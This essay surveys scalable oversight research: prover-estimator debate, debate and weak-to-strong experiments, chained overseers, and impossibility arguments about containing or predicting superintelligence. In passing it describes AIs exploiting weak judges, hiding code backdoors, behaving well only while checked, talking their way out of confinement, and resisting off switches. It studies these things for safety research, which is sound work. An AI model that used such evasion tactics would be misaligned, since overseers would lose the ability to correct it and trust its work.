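In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the false claim. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, which Alice splits in turn. She gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

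Suppose Alice splits a false argument into four claims, and neither AI can tell which one is false. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error will fall to about 6 points. She therefore gains little by making an argument too complicated to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can use this defense against any dishonest strategy, on average, without vastly more computation than Alice.

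Some researchers compare supervising a more capable AI to reviewing computer code. A reviewer often can't find a fault but can tell where faults are likely, and can ask the programmer for more tests. If the code works, the programmer can supply enough tests that no single one matters very much.

An honest Alice wins only if her argument is similarly robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a hundred necessary steps, ρ can be as high as 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could raise the doubt about the conclusion to 100%. Bob can defeat such an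 argument, even a correct one, by casting slight doubt on every step.

The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. This is the safer mistake, but it could be a serious one if the arguments people most need from a superintelligence are long and delicate. The work the proof requires of Bob also rises steeply with the number of claims Alice makes in each round, so that number has to stay small. The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

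### What the debate experiments have found

Irving and colleagues tested debate themselves in a very simple experiment. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and the judge, another program, saw only a few of the picture's pixels. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Khan and colleagues obtained the best-known early result on debate between language models in 2024. The debaters argued about a question on a passage that they had read but the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But much of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the passage, which is less useful if the judge can see everything but can't understand it. In an experiment Kenton led the same year, the judges had all the information, and debate didn't consistently beat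 letting them answer on their own.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In this version of debate, one AI solves a programming or logic problem, a second AI agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI judges whether it is correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, raising a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them, though five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added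 nothing. This is convenient, but hard to reconcile with the theory that debate gets its power from the additional rounds.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%,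 while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

The improvement for people is encouraging, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor supervisor, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the figure to 65.3%. The style of an argument can also sway judges. In an experiment with 369 people, changing one side's style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

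These experiments test debate as an aid to judgement, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way of training AI. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their mathematics experiment by adding a critic, which argued against each solution before the weaker model judged it. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak was small, but accuracy then stayed high for much longer than it did without the critic. This is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. However, Kenton and colleagues had to restrict what the critic could do, and they think it would otherwise learn by default to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

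Even if debate were much more reliable, it would be only part of an argument that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The safety argument requires four things: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once it is in use, and its job can tolerate some errors. The experiments provide some evidence about the first two, but only on questions with known answers.

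### Weak-to-strong training

In a debate, the strong systems help the judge. Weak-to-strong training instead relies on the strong system learning well from poor supervision. A weak model answers a set of questions, getting some wrong, and developers train a strong model on those answers as though they were all correct. The developers hope the strong model will become better at the task than the weak one.

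Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers can work because the strong model has already learned a lot from text. The answers may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. Random mistakes in them do limited harm, since they have no pattern for the strong model to copy. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If human supervisors always approve a certain kind of plausible falsehood, a capable model may learn to produce it.

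Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, "result" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's answers, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. Recovering 0% would mean that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

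Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They found that strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors but usually fell well short of what they were capable of. When they supervised GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level model on language tasks and encouraged GPT-4 to stick to answers it was confident in, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, the generation before it. They concluded that training on human approval might work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

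Encouraging the student to trust itself over its supervisor makes sense for questions of fact. It is riskier when the supervisor is trying to teach the student what people want, because it would encourage a student that misunderstands this to keep its mistaken view. A similar problem arises in the off-switch game, where the robot overrules the human once it is confident enough in its own judgement.

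Researchers have since tried to explain why students outperform their supervisors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically as a way of drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what the first stage of training contributes. If the effect depends on existing knowledge, it should be strongest where the model has already learned what people are trying to teach it. It would then help more with ordinary moral knowledge, which appears throughout the text that models learn from, than with judging something nobody has written about, such as whether a new kind of AI design is safe.

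Kenton and colleagues made a more recent measurement in their mathematics experiment, although their weak model marked the strong model's attempts instead of supplying answers. The weak model could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and the ceiling was 77.3%. The strong model peaked at 72.6% under simple marking, recovering about 56% of the gap, and at 74.7% with a critic, recovering about 76%. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for debate because they measure from the result of simple marking instead of from the weak model's score. All of these figures are from the best point in training, and under simple marking the strong model got worse afterwards.

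### Chains of overseers

A person might be able to supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves but not a superintelligence. If so, people could supervise the slightly more capable system until they trusted it, then use it to supervise a stronger one, and so on. Developers may do something like this anyway. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for AI development to proceed with each generation of models judging the next.

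Such a chain works only if every link does. If each of three links succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Shorter steps require more links, so whether they help depends on how much easier they make each link.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal players can each expect 0.5. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a 400-point gap gives about 0.91.

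In each of four games, Engels and colleagues had language models play both the overseer and the system trying to defeat oversight, and rated each model separately in each role. As a rough measure of general capability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Comparing the two sets of ratings showed how quickly models improved in each role as they became more capable overall. The researchers then calculated how well a chain of oversight would work if it used the best number of steps.

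Suppose models improve equally fast as overseers and as systems being overseen, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model. A system 800 points more capable than its overseer then has a 400-point advantage, so supervising it in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If a chain of overseers divides that gap into four steps of 200 points, each overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time. With eight steps of 100 points, each overseer succeeds 85% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 27% of the time because there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best if the overseer is at a disadvantage even against an equally capable model.

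The table gives their results for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

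Debate's success rate is much higher than the others in the table, but barely above the 50% a judge would achieve by guessing. The rates fall further as the supervised system becomes stronger.

The trends differ between games, which is some reason for hope. In Debate, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were much better at producing a working hidden fault but only slightly better at finding one. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater capability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

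The risk of losing control grows if people have to repeat the process. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, people are more likely than not to have lost control by the seventh attempt. A method that seems fairly safe when used once may therefore be inadequate for a company that releases several models a year.

Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the trends would continue and that the steps were independent, so these percentages are not forecasts for a real superintelligence. In a real chain, an overseer that had learned something wrong might pass it on to the next, or a later overseer might catch the mistake. The AI judges' mixed results in other debate experiments also matter here, because every overseer after the first would be an AI.

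### What tests on weaker systems leave open

In all of these experiments, people could still check the "strong" system because they had an answer key, ran the program or knew who the enemy was. This makes the experiments possible but limits what they can show about a system whose work nobody can check. A method might work well on the hardest problems people can understand and fail on slightly harder ones, and no test with an answer key would reveal this.

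The gap between supervisor and system was also fairly small. Kenton and colleagues point out that their two models had similar designs and learned from similar data, whereas people supervising a superintelligence might face quite different problems. They add that the comparison would be closer if each generation of AI supervised the next. Even then, the experiments would not test the first step, where people supervise the first system they can't fully check.

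Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, because a judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an objection to one line of the solution. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on questions of value or questions with no clear answer, which are the ones people most need help with.

The tests also provide little evidence about a system that has its own reasons to mislead its supervisors. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to act against the overseer. Kenton and colleagues told some of theirs to give wrong answers, and training soon overcame that instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. Soares and colleagues warned that a system that had acquired a goal of its own and understood its situation might behave well for as long as people could check its work.

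Experience outside the laboratory could eventually fill some of these gaps, but there is little so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. A company that used them would also need a way to notice when they stopped working. In the mathematics experiment, the model's marks kept rising as it got worse, and Kenton and colleagues could tell only because they had the correct answers.

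## What can be proved about controlling and predicting a smarter system

Tests on weaker systems can't guarantee that a method of control will work on a superintelligence. A mathematical proof might, but the best-known proofs in this area show that certain guarantees are impossible. Some people conclude from these proofs that control is impossible too.

### The halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody can build a perfect test for whether an AI will do harm. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will finish or run forever.

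We can easily tell that some programs will finish, such as one that counts to ten. But suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever finish. Running it would settle the question only if it stopped.

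In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will finish, and finishes otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about that program.

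Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. They imagine running any program in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then executing an instruction that harms people. The combined program does harm only if the first part finishes, so a perfect harm-checker would also reveal whether the first part finishes. No procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist. If the first part were a search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, the harm-checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for more than 280 years.

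*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of this argument to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953, Rice proved that the same limit applies to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But people easily recognise a chess program, even though Rice's theorem also means that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it plays only legal chess moves.

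### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and input, but not one that sometimes fails to finish, sometimes gives a wrong answer, or handles only some programs or inputs.

A checker could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe, and block the program if it doesn't find one. It would never approve a harmful program, though it would block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because they require a control strategy to let the AI act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. By their definition, leaving a dangerous AI switched off isn't containment either. The checker might be useless if it blocked nearly everything, but their proof doesn't show how much it would have to block.

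Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a checker could also make occasional mistakes, and write that at best people would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. That claim is much weaker than the title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls the containment algorithm "unusable".

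Finally, people only need to check the program they are about to run, not every possible program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any program, so checking it would mean checking every program. CSER replies that an AI could be built not to run arbitrary programs. Being able to run a program matters only if the system might run it. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also work through any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they choose.

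Alfonseca and colleagues address the suggestion that the design could be restricted. They note that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software is correct, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think people will want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which such restrictions would make impossible. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful AI requires and does not follow from the theorem.

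Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate how hard individual cases can be with "busy beavers", programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, for their number of internal states. The five-state champion takes 47,176,870 steps. When their paper was published, about 40 other five-state programs were still unresolved, and the record for six states was over 10^36,534 steps. An online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases in 2024. People can make progress on a problem that has no general solution, but a small increase in a program's size can make it much harder to analyse.

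The halting problem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory they could all be checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that this is impractical. Just one megabit of memory, tiny by modern standards, has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking them all would take a much bigger computer, which would then need checking itself.

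### Designing a system that people can check

Melo and colleagues accept that no general method can decide whether any given AI is aligned, but they argue that people can still build AI that is aligned by design. If engineers start with parts they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways they have proved preserve safety, they could build infinitely many systems, all of them safe. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also builds on the work of Alfonseca and colleagues, and studies when it is possible to prove that a machine has such properties.

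A simple neural network is easier to analyse than an arbitrary program because it performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. In principle, engineers could test all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. This is impractical even for inputs of 300 bits, less than a line of text, because there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues suggest an easier safeguard. A second program, called the judge, examines each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead gives a default answer that the judge accepts, such as declining to act. This guarantees that the system never releases an output the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the model.

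The judge is difficult to write, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem because the guarantee covers only what the judge can recognise. If developers trained the judge on human approval, it would approve the same plausible mistakes that people approve. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people can define harm precisely. Even with a perfect harm-checker, people would have to know what they wanted it to check for.

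Agents are harder to check than single answers. An agent runs a model repeatedly, using the result of each action to choose the next, and this loop may never end. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also approve every step of a plan that it would have rejected as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They say this only makes it possible, in principle, to check whether the agent is aligned, and doesn't make it aligned. Stopping the agent also doesn't stop whatever it has already set in motion, such as a machine it has built or a message it has sent.

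### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that controlling superintelligence is impossible. He complains that researchers work on the problem without having shown that control is possible.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car obeys literally and stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from exercise. He argues that none of these can guarantee both safety and human control.

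Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox based on the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Either way, he says, the AI is not under control.

This proves that no system can obey every order anyone could give it. But the same is true of soldiers and office workers, and their superiors still direct them. In practice, people need to be able to direct, correct and stop an AI, and an order to stop is not paradoxical. If an AI responded to "Disobey!" by asking what the person meant, the person could still switch it off. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses the paradox to argue that explicit control is structurally flawed. But her example of explicit control is a rule that removes social media posts containing certain keywords,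 and the paradox gives no reason to think such a rule would fail.

Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control is stronger. If the AI decides what is good for people, they are no longer in charge, even if they like the results. If people stay in charge, they may give foolish or malicious orders. He sees implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. The dilemma is real, but it concerns guarantees. A car that pulls over safely nearly every time and can always be overruled would still give its passengers a great deal of safety and control.

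Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. He cites a theorem that the simplest of the best possible regulators of a system must be a model of that system, and concludes that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem covers only the best possible regulators, and a much cruder one may be good enough. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling the movement of the air. Under another result, the law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Cutting the power is a single response that deals with thousands of faults, but only if the system can't prevent it. The question is therefore again whether a superintelligence would try to interfere with its off switch, and whether it could.

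Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even if developers had proved an AI safe, somebody could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version. The proof would not apply to that version, so people would also have to secure the software or prevent its misuse.

### Whether anything less than certainty is enough

Yampolskiy concedes that partial control may be possible and that people can build "Safer AI", but he dismisses this because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) likewise argue that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high.

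Small risks of losing control add up, as they do when a company repeats an imperfect method of oversight for each new model. But the risk might not stay the same. If the yearly chance of permanently losing control started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would never reach 2%. Lasting control therefore does not require certainty, but people would need to keep making the systems safer.

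Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber. The impossibility results don't support those odds. A proof that nobody can be certain of safety is compatible with a 99% chance of disaster and with a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is high needs other arguments, such as those about what training produces and why a capable system might resist correction.

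Haider accepts most of Yampolskiy's conclusions but draws a more useful lesson from them. She defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. She thinks this is unattainable, so she recommends putting resources into detecting unexpected behaviour and limiting the damage. Engineers already treat most other dangerous technologies this way, but they can usually learn from accidents, and they might not be able to do so with a superintelligence.

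### Vinge's wall across the future

Half of Haider's definition is about prediction, and some writers have argued that people face an absolute limit there too. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a character with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

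In his 1993 essay, Vinge applied the same idea to history. He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence is created, "our models must be discarded", and he called this point the Singularity. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. Science-fiction writers could once set unknowable civilisations millions of years in the future, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to their own time.

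Vinge still made predictions about superintelligence, for example that people couldn't safely confine one. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would get through three years of thinking in about a minute and a half, and could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The argument is sensible, but it assumes the mind would want to get out. Vinge could predict the result without knowing what advice the mind would give because he thought he knew what it wanted.

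In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove part of Vinge's claim. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence would make. That person could make the same decisions, so they would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

The argument is persuasive if "every decision" is meant literally and the person has no help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point about chess but specifies that the prediction is "without machine aid". Developers with a second copy of a system can sometimes learn what it will do by giving the copy the same input, even if they don't understand why. This works only if they know in advance what situation the system will face. A person might also be able to work out a speed superintelligence's decisions, but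 only long after it had made them.

The argument also doesn't show that a person can't predict most decisions, or the important ones. Yampolskiy himself says people may still be able to do better than chance. In a simple enough game, they can do much better. Anyone who can play noughts and crosses perfectly can't be surprised by a better player, because there is no better way to play.

### Predicting the result without the moves

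Yampolskiy's own examples show that people can make useful predictions about a smarter system. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized this point in 2008. A weak player facing a chess master can be very confident of losing without being able to foresee the master's moves. Even someone who guessed each move correctly half the time would have only about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row.

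This combination of uncertainty about actions and confidence about results is called Vingean uncertainty. *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and someone who knows little about chess gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same chances. This person would predict the next move identically for both opponents, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

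A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but the same move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason its opponent missed. Deep Blue chooses its moves because they help it win. Anyone who knows this can predict the result of the game, though a list of probabilities for each move leaves it out. Elo ratings similarly predict how often one player will beat another without predicting any moves.

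### Why prediction brings back alignment

People can predict that Deep Blue will win only if they know that its goal is to win. If a programmer had accidentally reversed a sign in its code, so that lost positions scored highest, it would have used all its skill to lose.

Suppose people are 90% sure that they know an AI's goal, and that the AI achieves whatever goal it has half the time. There is then a 45% chance that they get the result they want and a 5% chance that the AI achieves some other goal. If the AI improves until it succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of the result they want rises to about 89%, but the chance that it achieves the wrong goal nearly doubles, to 9.9%. However capable the AI becomes, people can't be more than 90% sure of getting the result they want unless they become surer of its goal.

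Observing the AI might help predict what it will do, but only to a degree. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an AI's past decisions reveal about what it will do when its environment changes. Sometimes they rule out certain decisions, and sometimes they rule out none. In one example, a medical AI's behaviour is consistent with several internal models of how the world works. After its environment changes, these models would lead to different decisions, and nobody can tell which model the AI has learned. Predicting an AI may therefore require knowing what it believes as well as what it wants. Knowing its beliefs matters less in chess because both players know the rules and can see the whole board.

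In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom suggests another way to predict what a superintelligence will want. He argues that people will create the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence those systems' values. Forecasters could list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and predict that the world will settle into a state favoured by one of those sets of values. But this works only if somebody has solved the alignment problem, so that developers can give a superintelligence the values they intend.

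If nobody knows a superintelligence's goal, forecasters can still look for means that would serve many different goals. In *Vingean uncertainty*'s example, people who find a huge alien machine might recognise that its cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a superintelligence to seek energy and computing hardware. Yampolskiy goes too far when he says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, since nobody knows how strong that tendency is.

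### What forecasters can still rely on

Physical limits are the safest basis for prediction. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that even if people can't say what will happen after a dominant AI arrives, they can use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. A superintelligence presumably couldn't travel faster than light or turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

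Some limits on prediction apply even to a superintelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further. This would stop a superintelligence from planning everything in advance, but it could still adjust as it went along, just as a good pinball player keeps the ball in play without predicting 12 bounces ahead.

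Physical limits are less helpful where people understand the subject poorly. Chemists know a lot about what chemicals can do, but nobody knows the limits of what a very clever argument could persuade someone to do. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison in which a tenth-century society could not have contained a twentieth-century one. People in the tenth century would have been wrong about what was impossible, and people today may be wrong about some things too.

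More specific predictions are possible because any AI needs hardware and electricity, whatever its goals. Someone who knows how much hardware exists and how much each copy of a model uses can estimate how many copies can run at once. The estimate will be too low if the AI finds a way to run on less hardware. Bostrom thinks economics might also predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences.

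Forecasters can also be right about the large scale while knowing little about the details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer-generated patterns. For some of these, the only way to find out exactly what will happen is to run the program, but researchers can still predict the large-scale behaviour with a simpler model. Nobody has shown that a world with superintelligence would be predictable in this way, but Vinge's argument doesn't rule that out.

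The hardest thing to predict about a superintelligence is how it would achieve its goals. Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to know its moves in advance, because no move on a chessboard could hurt anyone. Yampolskiy points out that outside a game, there are countless ways to reach any desirable result, and most are unsafe or have bad side effects. A forecaster might correctly predict that a superintelligence would find a cure for a disease without knowing whether it would test the cure on volunteers or infect people in secret. Developers could limit the system to a short list of harmless actions, as in chess, but that would make it much less useful.

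## How AI research done by AI could speed itself up

People would have to solve these problems before a superintelligence arrives, so it matters how fast AI improves. The speed used to depend mainly on how many researchers a company had and how many computers they could use. It now also depends on AI itself, because AI systems do a growing share of the research. If better AI does better research, each improvement could help the next one come sooner.

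### One trip round the loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to the workforce again.

Suppose a company's AI researchers find a way to run a model with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same computers, which gives it twice as many AI researchers. If they instead find a way to train a model with half the computation, the company can train a more capable model on the hardware it already has and get better AI researchers. Either way, more or better researchers will be looking for the next improvement.

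Many technologies have helped to improve themselves. For example, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. But a faster chip doesn't add engineers, who still do much of the work. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process. Chan and colleagues illustrate how much this could matter with the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is a reason to expect extra researchers to help, but losing nine tenths of a workforce could easily do more harm than a tenfold increase would do good.

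AI can improve itself much faster through software than through hardware. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, but better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. According to Ord, improving a scaffold (the program that supplies a model with instructions and tools) can take seconds, improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

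Shorter loops give improvements more chances to compound. If a software loop takes a month and each cycle improves the AI by 10%, the AI will be about 300 times better after five years. A chip loop that takes five years will have completed one cycle in that time. However, Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly because each changes only a small part of the system. For example, a model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

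Most studies therefore hold the number of computers fixed and examine whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also think AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that AI fully automates. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, they can often measure whether a change has worked, and AI companies know more about their own work than about anyone else's.

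AI could keep speeding up AI research without becoming better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. An AI could become extraordinarily good at making training cheaper, and so speed up further AI research, without getting much better at running a business or treating patients. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time before most people saw any effect on their own work.

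### How many AI researchers a company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 of them, or ten trillion, each day. In a test where AI systems worked on AI research problems for up to eight hours, the systems produced an average of 500,000 tokens per attempt. If that is a day's work for one researcher, the company could run

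10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

researchers, or 20 million. The number of tokens in a research day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The main assumption is that an AI with the skill of an expert researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it had to reason for ten times as long to do a day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 2 million. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all of its tokens for research and none for customers, but with 1% of them it could still run 200,000 AI researchers, or 20,000 at the bottom of the range.

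It is much harder to say what so many researchers would achieve. They would often duplicate one another's work and would all need to run experiments on the same computers. Two versions of the model in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) give opposite answers on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Chan and colleagues also point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do what one genius could.

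A company's workforce of AI researchers could grow quickly even if the company bought no more chips. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a company could run a hundred times as many AI researchers for the same money after between eight months and just over two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so a company relying on better software alone would need longer to reach that number. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

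### Why better designers may not be enough

AI could keep designing better AI without producing the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose people build a machine 10% more capable than they are. It designs a machine 5% more capable than itself, which designs one 2.5% more capable than itself, and the gains keep halving. Each machine improves on the last, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the people who built the first one.

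In a 2012 reply to commentators on his 2010 paper about the intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise. He called it the "proportionality thesis", the claim that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If this were true, a machine 10% more capable than its designers could design another 10% more capable than itself, and capability would double about every seven generations. Even then, progress would speed up only if later generations took less time to build, which is a separate assumption, though smarter designers might well work faster.

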